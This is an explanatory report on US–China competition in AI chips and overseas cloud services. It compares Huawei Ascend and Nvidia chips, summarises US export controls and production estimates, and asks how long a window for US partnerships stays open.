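# US–China competition in AI chips and overseas cloud, and the timing of US partnerships

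## What is the "window", and what are the two countries competing to supply?

The United States and China are competing to supply other countries with AI chips, the data centres and cloud services that house them, and the models and applications that run on them. Since 2025, American officials and executives have argued that this competition has a deadline. They reason that US firms lead today, that Chinese firms cannot yet serve foreign buyers in volume, and that a country that builds on one side's technology will be slow to switch. They conclude that American AI must reach partner countries before Chinese rivals can supply them. The White House wrote in its July 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, that the country must turn its current lead "into an enduring global alliance". *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, a 2026 Just Security critique of the government's main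 export scheme, describes the scheme's aim as building market share "before Chinese competitors lock it up".

The window is the period in which that plan can work, while US firms can supply partners at scale, Chinese firms cannot, and partners' choices will last.

### The AI stack

People in the industry speak of an AI "stack" because each part of an AI service depends on the part below it. President Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets out what a "full-stack" export package must contain. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services form the bottom layer. Data pipelines come next, then AI models, then applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. The package must also include security measures for the models and systems. A buyer can get these parts from different countries. For example, a ministry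 can run a Chinese model on American chips, and many governments that want American chips already have Chinese networking equipment.

Most of the argument about timing concerns the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that compared Huawei's and Nvidia's chips in 2026, its two core parts are the logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed beside it. Both rest on an interposer, a base layer whose dense wiring carries data between them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

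AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because with ordinary memory they would spend much of their time waiting for data. Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can pass to the processor in a given period. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market for HBM.

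The logic die depends on the process node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometres. A newer node packs transistors more densely, so the same area of silicon can do more computation. By Epoch AI's figures, the process that Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer uses for Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production in China fits 113 million. A designer stuck on the older node can compensate by using more silicon, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and larger packages are harder to assemble.

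How much this handicap matters depends on whether the chip is used for training or inference. Training builds a model. For the most advanced models, it takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and many of them lose time waiting for data from the others. Inference runs the finished model for users, and it has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's request and needs mainly computing power. In decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and needs mainly memory bandwidth. A chip too weak to compete in training may still be worth buying for inference. Industry experts described Huawei's Ascend chips as quite capable, particularly for running AI services, in a May 2025 Bloomberg story that Free Malaysia Today ran as *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*.

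Analysts calculate a country's or company's compute, or total processing capacity, by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures a chip's rated performance relative to that of Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overstates the usefulness of chips with immature software.

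A cloud provider builds or leases a data centre, secures the electricity, installs and connects the machines, maintains the software and rents out the computing power, so a bank or a ministry can use accelerators without importing any. Selling cloud services abroad is therefore a second way into a foreign market, and US law treats it differently from selling chips. Chris McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Chinese companies may rent American AI chips through the cloud but may not own and operate the restricted ones. Much of any cloud firm's business runs on general-purpose servers without accelerators, so the number of data centres a firm has abroad is a poor guide to its AI capacity.

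### The firms

| Role | Supplying the US stack | Supplying the Chinese stack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei (the Ascend line), Cambricon |
| Logic manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron | CXMT |
| Cloud | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |

What Washington calls the American stack depends partly on allies for its lowest layers. Nvidia is the leading chip designer and AMD its main American competitor, but neither makes its own chips. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes Nvidia's chips, and two South Korean firms and the American company Micron dominate the supply of memory.

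The Chinese side is narrower. Huawei designs chips, builds them into large systems and sells cloud services. Its domestic manufacturer is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only now expanding its output of HBM. Foundry capacity and memory supply also limit the plans of Cambricon, a smaller chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware. The cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent need accelerators for their data centres at home before they can install many abroad. They spend about a seventh as much on AI data centres as American cloud companies do, which McGuire attributes mainly to a lack of chips.

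### The export controls

American law accounts for much of the difference between those two columns. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. It could restrict a Taiwanese company because TSMC relies on American equipment, and the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that foreign firms make with such equipment.

Broader controls followed in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, announced limits on China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Any Chinese factory making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, with the transistor designs that advanced chips use, would need a licence for controlled American goods,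 and a Chinese-owned factory should expect a refusal. In October 2023 the bureau updated the rules to stop companies headquartered in China from getting round the ban on AI chips by buying them through subsidiaries in third countries, so the controls apply to Chinese cloud firms both at home and abroad.

Huawei could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of it from Samsung, until 2 December 2024, when the bureau blocked these purchases in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The new rules covered all HBM more advanced than HBM2, which dates from 2016, and applied to the South Korean makers because they too use American equipment. The package also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine and licensing restrictions on 140 more entities.

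The other gap was foreign manufacturing. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the rules. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips of seven nanometres or finer to Chinese customers, according to The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* (2024). Two months later the department extended its restrictions to chip factories everywhere. Under *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), they need a licence to export certain advanced chips unless a trusted designer vouches for the chips or an approved firm verifies their transistor count. Chinese designers can no longer legally have advanced AI chips made abroad, so they must use factories in China.

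The US has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip well above the earlier limits.

### How the deadline entered the debate

Restrictions on China limit Chinese supply, while restrictions on other countries limit American supply. The idea of a window took hold in 2025 during an argument over the second kind. That January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped sales of advanced chips to most countries.

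Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had argued for moving quickly in a post earlier that month. He said that China was offering developing countries subsidised chips and help with data centres, and that a country which standardised on China's platform would probably keep relying on it (Fortune, 2025). He also predicted, in a passage later quoted by the investment firm BOND, that the contest for influence would probably go to "the fastest first mover". On 8 May he told a Senate committee that whoever gets to the world market first "will be difficult to supplant" (Axios, 2025). Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, warned the committee that other technologies would come into play if the rest of the world could not fully adopt America's (TechTarget). Both companies would have lost sales under the caps. That does not make the executives wrong, but neither gave the senators an estimate of how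 soon a Chinese alternative would arrive.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known version of the argument. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) recounts that he posted on the day of the hearing that the diffusion rule "must go". On 20 May he wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration had rescinded the rule "just in time". He was reacting to a Malaysian deputy minister's speech about Huawei chips, which her office retracted within a day. Malaysiakini's *Govt backpedals on Huawei AI rollout amid US-China tensions* reported that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country. The episode was weak evidence that Chinese supply had arrived, but Sacks's reasoning did not depend on it. He held that the United States had limited time to entrench itself in Southeast Asia and the Middle East because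 Huawei was catching up with Nvidia.

Two months later this was official policy. The Action Plan, as quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, calls failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send countries to America's rivals. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objected to the premise that the rest of the world is a market to which either the United States or China will supply the full AI stack. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had already described another outcome, in which a group of middle-ranking countries builds a modest stack of its own that is good enough for most purposes and leaves them less dependent on either country.

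### Three conditions that can fail separately

The window is open only while American supply is available, Chinese supply is not, and countries' choices of supplier are lasting. It would close if any one of these conditions failed, and each failure would call for a different remedy. People who say it is closing usually mean that Huawei is catching up. Whether it is open can also vary by layer of technology, such as chips, models or cloud services. In 2026, The Daily Wire quoted Sacks as defining winning as 80 percent of the world using America's technology stack. That measure is hard to apply to a country with Nvidia chips, a Chinese model and a local cloud company.

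American supply means chips that a partner can use. After a deal is announced, the seller still needs an export licence, the buyer needs finance, a building and electricity, and Nvidia must have chips left after serving its US customers, whose demand, McGuire writes, it can barely meet. In May 2025 the administration announced deals to ship chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, probably more than a million in the end, but the shipments still needed licences. By September 2025 Sacks himself was warning, in remarks that Webull carried, that Huawei would "fill out purchase orders as American companies fill out forms". The export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025 had its first deadline for bids at the end of June 2026. If such delays last long enough, the window closes even if Chinese chips don't improve. The partner may then wait, scale down its plans or build the modest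 stack that CSIS describes, rather than turn to China.

The window, as defined here, would end if China supplied a steady flow of chips or cloud capacity to many buyers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2025 that Huawei could not sell enough chips abroad to matter, according to The Daily Wire. CSIS likewise judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term in countries that Washington refused or kept waiting. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei might still supply a few thousand chips for a project that Beijing wants to show off, but a sale of that size would not end the window. Washington could itself bring about a larger Chinese supply by allowing large sales of the H200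 to China. McGuire argues that such sales would let Chinese firms build AI data centres around the world that compete with American ones for the first time.

A lead creates a deadline only if buyers' choices last. If buyers can switch suppliers easily, either country can win back in three years a sale it loses now. The argument that choices will last rests on lock-in, where the cost of switching keeps a buyer with its current supplier. Just Security's article argues that full-stack packages make later switching to Chinese vendors less likely, and it warns of a repeat of 5G mobile networks, in which Chinese equipment became part of critical systems across the developing world. But it also describes how France put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, then moved to a French vendor after years of argument about whether the US government could reach the data. Governments that have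 watched such disputes are wary of lock-in, so the more firmly an American package would bind them, the less willing they may be to sign while the window is open.

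## How good are Chinese AI chips, and how many can China make?

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, and that the average Nvidia chip will have roughly seven times the rated computing power. Nvidia's output would therefore provide about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. Each of these numbers depends on what one counts, and the gap is much smaller for some kinds of work.

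### How the chips compare

In 2026 Huawei is making the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and the newer Ascend 950. The 950 comes in two versions with the same computing die but different memory. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT is for decode and training. Among American chips, the H100 is the standard unit of comparison, and the B300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

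| Chip | Arithmetic (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 at 16 bits | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 at 16 bits, 1.98 at 8 bits | about the same as the 950DT |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 at 4 bits | 8 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Bits are the binary digits a chip uses for each number. A chip can process more numbers a second if they have fewer bits, but they are less precise, so a fair comparison uses the same number of bits for both chips. At 8 bits, the 950 does half as many calculations a second as the H100, a chip from 2022. At 4 bits, the B300 does 6.75 times as many as the 950.

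Comparing speeds across different number formats makes Huawei's 950PR look better. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* places the 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200, probably because the 950PR's 4-bit speed almost equals the H100's 8-bit speed. That comparison has some meaning for models that tolerate 4-bit numbers, since the H100 has no native 4-bit mode. But the 950PR still has only about half the H100's memory bandwidth.

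Whether the 950 is a step backwards also depends on the number format. McGuire pointed out in December 2025 that Huawei's 950 would have less total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, than the 910C it was replacing. In H100-equivalents (H100e), a 910C counts for 0.79 and a 950 for 0.51. But the 950 is faster for models served in the 8-bit floating-point format that many recent models use, because the 910C can't run that format natively.

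The new chip is weaker on the older measure partly because Huawei used less silicon in it. The 910C has two computing dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI attributes the change to yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. Applying the same defect density to Huawei's dies gives yields of about 18 percent for the 910C's and 35 percent for the 950's. SMIC's real yields are not public, but the example shows why Huawei might accept a weaker chip that it can make in quantity.

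Memory is the reason for the two versions. Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had designed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, because a purported image of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the computing dies for HBM. Slow memory has little effect on prefill, but in decode the 950PR would spend much of its time waiting for data. Its nearest American equivalent is Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth.

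The gap narrows further when price is included. No authoritative price exists for Huawei's 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. On those figures, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar. A customer who mainly needs fast decode might therefore find the 950DT competitive on purchase price, although Huawei's weaker software and the electricity needed to run more chips would make it less attractive.

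The assumed price of $20,000 a chip may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, or $8,000 a chip if it sells 1.5 million. Huawei based its forecast on orders it had already received, so the final figure could be higher. If it isn't, either most Ascends sell for far less than $20,000 or Huawei will sell fewer than Epoch AI expects.

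### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2026 on the supply of HBM, because HBM limits Huawei's output. For each source of HBM, it identified the chip that could use that memory and calculated how many chips the supply would support. The last column below shows each count multiplied by the chip's rating relative to an H100, and the results add up to Epoch AI's published total.

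| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

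The count of 950PRs is Huawei's own reported production target. By early 2026, CXMT was already making enough LPDDR memory for hundreds of thousands of them, so the factories that make the computing dies may limit production of this chip more than memory does. JP Morgan estimates, as cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. An Ascend that Huawei ships in December would therefore have entered the factory around April.

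Epoch AI estimated how many more 910Cs Huawei could make from its stockpile of HBM. Chinese firms had accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used four stacks in each of about 300,000 older 910B chips and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs, and had lost more because a fifth of packages failed. That left about 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

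The leftover memory stacks can't go into the 950DT, whose four memory positions each need a newer stack of at least 24 gigabytes. CXMT and XMC can supply enough newer stacks for about 240,000 chips. The other 80,000 chips depend on smuggling. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and describes it as highly speculative.

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units in this estimate and more than 40% of the compute. The 910C contributes a large share of the compute because it has the higher rating. Epoch AI expects the stockpile used to make it to run out in 2026.

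Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, provide about 23 million H100 equivalents of computing power, or 3.9 per chip. Huawei's chips average 0.59. Huawei's total of 880,000 H100 equivalents is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI says that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, this figure would reach only 6 percent.

The range is so narrow because of its weaker assumptions. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year. Without these assumptions, the estimate of Huawei's 950DTs with Chinese HBM would be four times as high, at 960,000, and Huawei's share would rise to about 5.4 percent.

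The 950DT could also arrive late. In September 2026 Xu said that systems built on it were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to a company transcript published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). The first cluster built on the chip began operating in China in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). If none of the 320,000 expected 950DTs counted towards 2026, Huawei's share would fall to about 3.1 percent.

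Huawei's share is larger when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance, because a 950DT has half the B300's bandwidth but less than a sixth of its 4-bit arithmetic performance. Huawei's share comes to between 5 and 6 percent when the total bandwidth of its Ascend chips is compared with the total implied by Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia.

### Earlier estimates and why they agree

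McGuire reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with quite different unit counts. In his median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and one million in 2026. His high case doubled both numbers. In both cases, he assumed that Huawei's 2026 output would be split equally between the 910C and the 950, and that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips that year. Huawei's compute was just under 3 percent of Nvidia's in the median case and about 5 percent in the high case, though his summary gives 4 percent for the high case.

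The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated 805,000, which looked generous at the time. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. The Commerce Department's figure was therefore too low by a factor of about four, which is a reason to treat any single count of Chinese chips with caution.

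Even an error this large changes the conclusion little, because each additional chip adds little computing power. By Epoch AI's measure, McGuire's figure of one million chips for 2026 equals about 650,000 H100e, or 2.8 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. His figure of two million equals about 1.3 million H100e, or 5.6 percent. Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia in 2026, assuming the mix of Huawei chips in Epoch AI's own estimate.

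Some of the confusion over production numbers comes from counting dies as chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. The 910C and the 950 each contain two computing dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 such chips.

Patel and colleagues predicted that in 2026 SMIC could produce more than enough computing dies, but that memory would hold Huawei back. If Huawei could get no more foreign HBM, they wrote, it would be unable to make even a million chips that year, because CXMT's output would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That range is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, and Huawei later planned half of its 2026 output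 around it. The HBM shortage has therefore limited the performance of Huawei's chips more than their number.

These estimates aren't fully independent. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis's figures, and Epoch AI takes its CXMT capacity numbers from the same firm. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged Chinese memory production, their estimates will share some of the error. McGuire was also arguing for keeping the export controls, though he chose a high case that worked against his argument.

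### What SuperPoDs gain and what they cost

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. A large model is spread over many chips, which constantly exchange partial results. This exchange is fastest within a scale-up domain, a group of chips that share a dedicated network. Nvidia's current domain is a single rack of 72 chips. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second outside it.

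Huawei connects many more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Huawei had installed more than 300 of the 384-chip systems by September 2025, according to Xu. A year later it had installed more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

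Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the rack that Nvidia planned for late 2026, and 56.8 times as many processors. The processor figure counts each Nvidia package as two processors, because Nvidia then called the rack NVL144, after its number of dies. Nvidia has since renamed it NVL72. Counted by package, Huawei uses 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, so one Nvidia Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT.

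Large groups of chips suit some models better than others. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the network into many specialised parts and sends each piece of text through only a few. With thousands of chips, an operator can spread out these experts so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The messages between experts are numerous but tiny. Huawei says that 96 percent of them are two bytes long, so narrow connections between chips matter less. Epoch AI thinks the SuperPoD could best make up for its weak chips on this kind of work.

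Other workloads would expose a weakness in the network. In Nvidia's rack, and in the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have short, fast links, but data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared connections that may be congested. Huawei's figure of one terabyte per second, counted in one direction, is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. The data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell whether it does, such as how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other.

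Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of that power goes to optical links, which large systems need because copper cables carry fast signals only a short way. More links also mean more parts that can fail. In Huawei's next design, replacing 40,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 new units saves more than 550 kilowatts in a system of 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip, according to Huawei figures reported by TechNode.

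Chip production also limits how many large clusters Huawei can build. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill 39 SuperPoDs, while Nvidia's output for the year would fill about 82,000 racks of 72 chips each. Huawei said in September 2026 that it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, said that China would have six or seven frontier AI labs over the next two years and that they would need infrastructure on this scale, according to the transcript published by LiveNews.co.nz. Six such clusters would take 1.5 million chips, which equals Huawei's total production across all chip types in 2026.

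### Software

The figures so far describe what the chips could do if they were never idle. How close they come to that performance depends largely on software, which divides a model among the chips, schedules the movement of data and turns each operation into instructions the hardware can run. Huawei's software, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI judges it to be years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

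Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of one type of Nvidia rack running two inference programs. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second with one program and 9,228 with the other. That gap is nearly as big as the gap in specifications between an Ascend 950 and a B300.

The best public figure for how much of their rated performance Huawei's chips lose in practice comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to McGuire, its researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although it is rated at about 80 percent. The 910C therefore loses about a quarter of its rated performance relative to Nvidia's chip. Software may not explain the whole loss, since McGuire also describes Ascend chips as less reliable than Nvidia's. If every Ascend chip lost the same proportion, Huawei's share for 2026 would be about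 2.9 percent instead of 3.8.

Huawei's chips have been harder to use for training than for inference. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users from Western hardware in September 2025.

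In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model with optimisations for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. It had given Huawei early access to the model, but not Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure now runs on Ascend chips. V4 has up to one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) but activates only about 37 billion at each step, which favours hardware that is efficient at inference over hardware with more raw computing power.

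The 950 should also be easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips used an execution model incompatible with programs written for Nvidia chips, and the 950 adds support for the execution model CUDA is built on. Huawei has released much of CANN as open-source code and is connecting its chips to widely used tools such as PyTorch. Epoch AI thinks CANN could plausibly improve, because Chinese labs short of compute have a strong reason to find its faults and help Huawei fix them. But it notes that these labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

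It is unclear whether Huawei has solved its problems with training. In September 2026 Xu called the results of training tests on the 950DT "pretty good" and predicted that many Chinese models would train on it from 2027. That month analysts told the Associated Press that AI model training in China still often relied on US chips (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). Huawei has yet to show that a leading lab has trained a frontier model on the 950DT from start to finish.

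### Leading in China is different from leading in the world

Besides Huawei, China's AI chip designers include Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, Baidu and Alibaba. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 AI chips in 2026, and its chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its best chip in late 2025 had 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. McGuire calculated that 300,000 of these chips would provide 12 percent of the compute in his high estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. As these companies expand, they compete with Huawei for scarce HBM, so an increase in one company's output may be partly offset by a decrease in another's.

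Together these companies have taken most of their home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports AI server forecasts by TrendForce, a Taipei research firm.

| Supplier of the chips in China's AI servers | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |
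| Foreign companies, including Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |

Other accounts put Nvidia's share even lower. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that its share in China had "dropped to zero". He meant only Nvidia's AI accelerators, whereas TrendForce's figure covers all foreign suppliers over a whole year. According to Tom's Hardware, the H200 sales that Washington approved had stalled because US regulators required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Xu said in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but added that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

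These market shares are a poor measure of how much China can produce. The Chinese suppliers' combined share rose from 66 to 79 percent, but a fall of about half in foreign sales would have caused that rise even if Chinese output hadn't grown. Output did grow, and Huawei's unit count nearly doubled. Still, when a government restricts imports, local firms can win almost the entire market while their customers remain short of chips. In September Xu said that Huawei could not satisfy even Chinese demand.

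China accounts for a far smaller share of the world's new AI compute than American chip designers do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e would put the national total at about 1.1 million. McGuire estimated that the chips Google designed for itself in 2025 equalled 34 percent of Nvidia's compute. If that ratio held in 2026, Nvidia and Google together would account for about 31 million H100e, and China would make between 3 and 4 percent of the three-way total. Including AMD and other American designers would lower China's share further.

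## When could China have AI chips to spare for export?

Each year, China can export only the AI chips it makes or imports beyond what domestic buyers take. In 2026 it has none to spare. Huawei cannot fill its Chinese orders, and the Nvidia chips that reached China, legally or not, did not end the shortage.

A Chinese company that gets Nvidia chips may need fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, which leaves more for foreign buyers. A company that rents computing power in Malaysia also needs fewer chips at home.

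### Output through 2028

Epoch AI projects Huawei's output through 2028 by counting only high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. It starts with the number of silicon wafers that CXMT begins turning into HBM each month, and assumes Huawei's share of this memory shrinks as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month | Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM |
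|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Epoch AI adds a tenth as much HBM from XMC, all of it for Huawei.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's total of nearly 100 million. That would be about eight times Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's output would more than quadruple over the same two years, so Huawei's would rise only from roughly half a percent of Nvidia's to about 1 percent. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

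Much of that growth would only replace lost supplies, because chips with Chinese HBM account for 120,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026. If Huawei lost its foreign HBM and the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR, its total in 2028 would be barely higher than in 2026.

Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory alongside those with HBM. Another 750,000 chips a year like the 950PR would add about 380,000 H100e, though Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with slower memory. Smuggled HBM could add more. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion. Epoch AI calls this amount implausibly large, and even then Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

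Whether China will have chips to spare depends on how its output compares with its own needs. Comparing its output with Nvidia's is useful mainly for judging world market share. If the other Chinese designers use their memory as efficiently as Huawei, China would produce about 1.5 million H100e with domestic HBM in 2028. A continuing supply of 950PRs would raise that to about 1.85 million, nearly 70 percent more than China's 1.1 million in 2026.

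### From scarce memory to weak chips

By 2028, memory should be less of a limit, and the weakness of each chip should matter more. Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's total advantage over Huawei's domestically supplied output into its advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
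| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT and XMC make more HBM and waste less of it. The gap in computing power per gigabyte widens because Nvidia moves to its Rubin Ultra chip while Huawei's chips improve more slowly. The figure for 2028 is uncertain because reports of Rubin Ultra's memory have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia put more memory in each chip, it could make fewer of them and its total advantage would shrink.

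Huawei looks better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode. By that measure, its domestically supplied output would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

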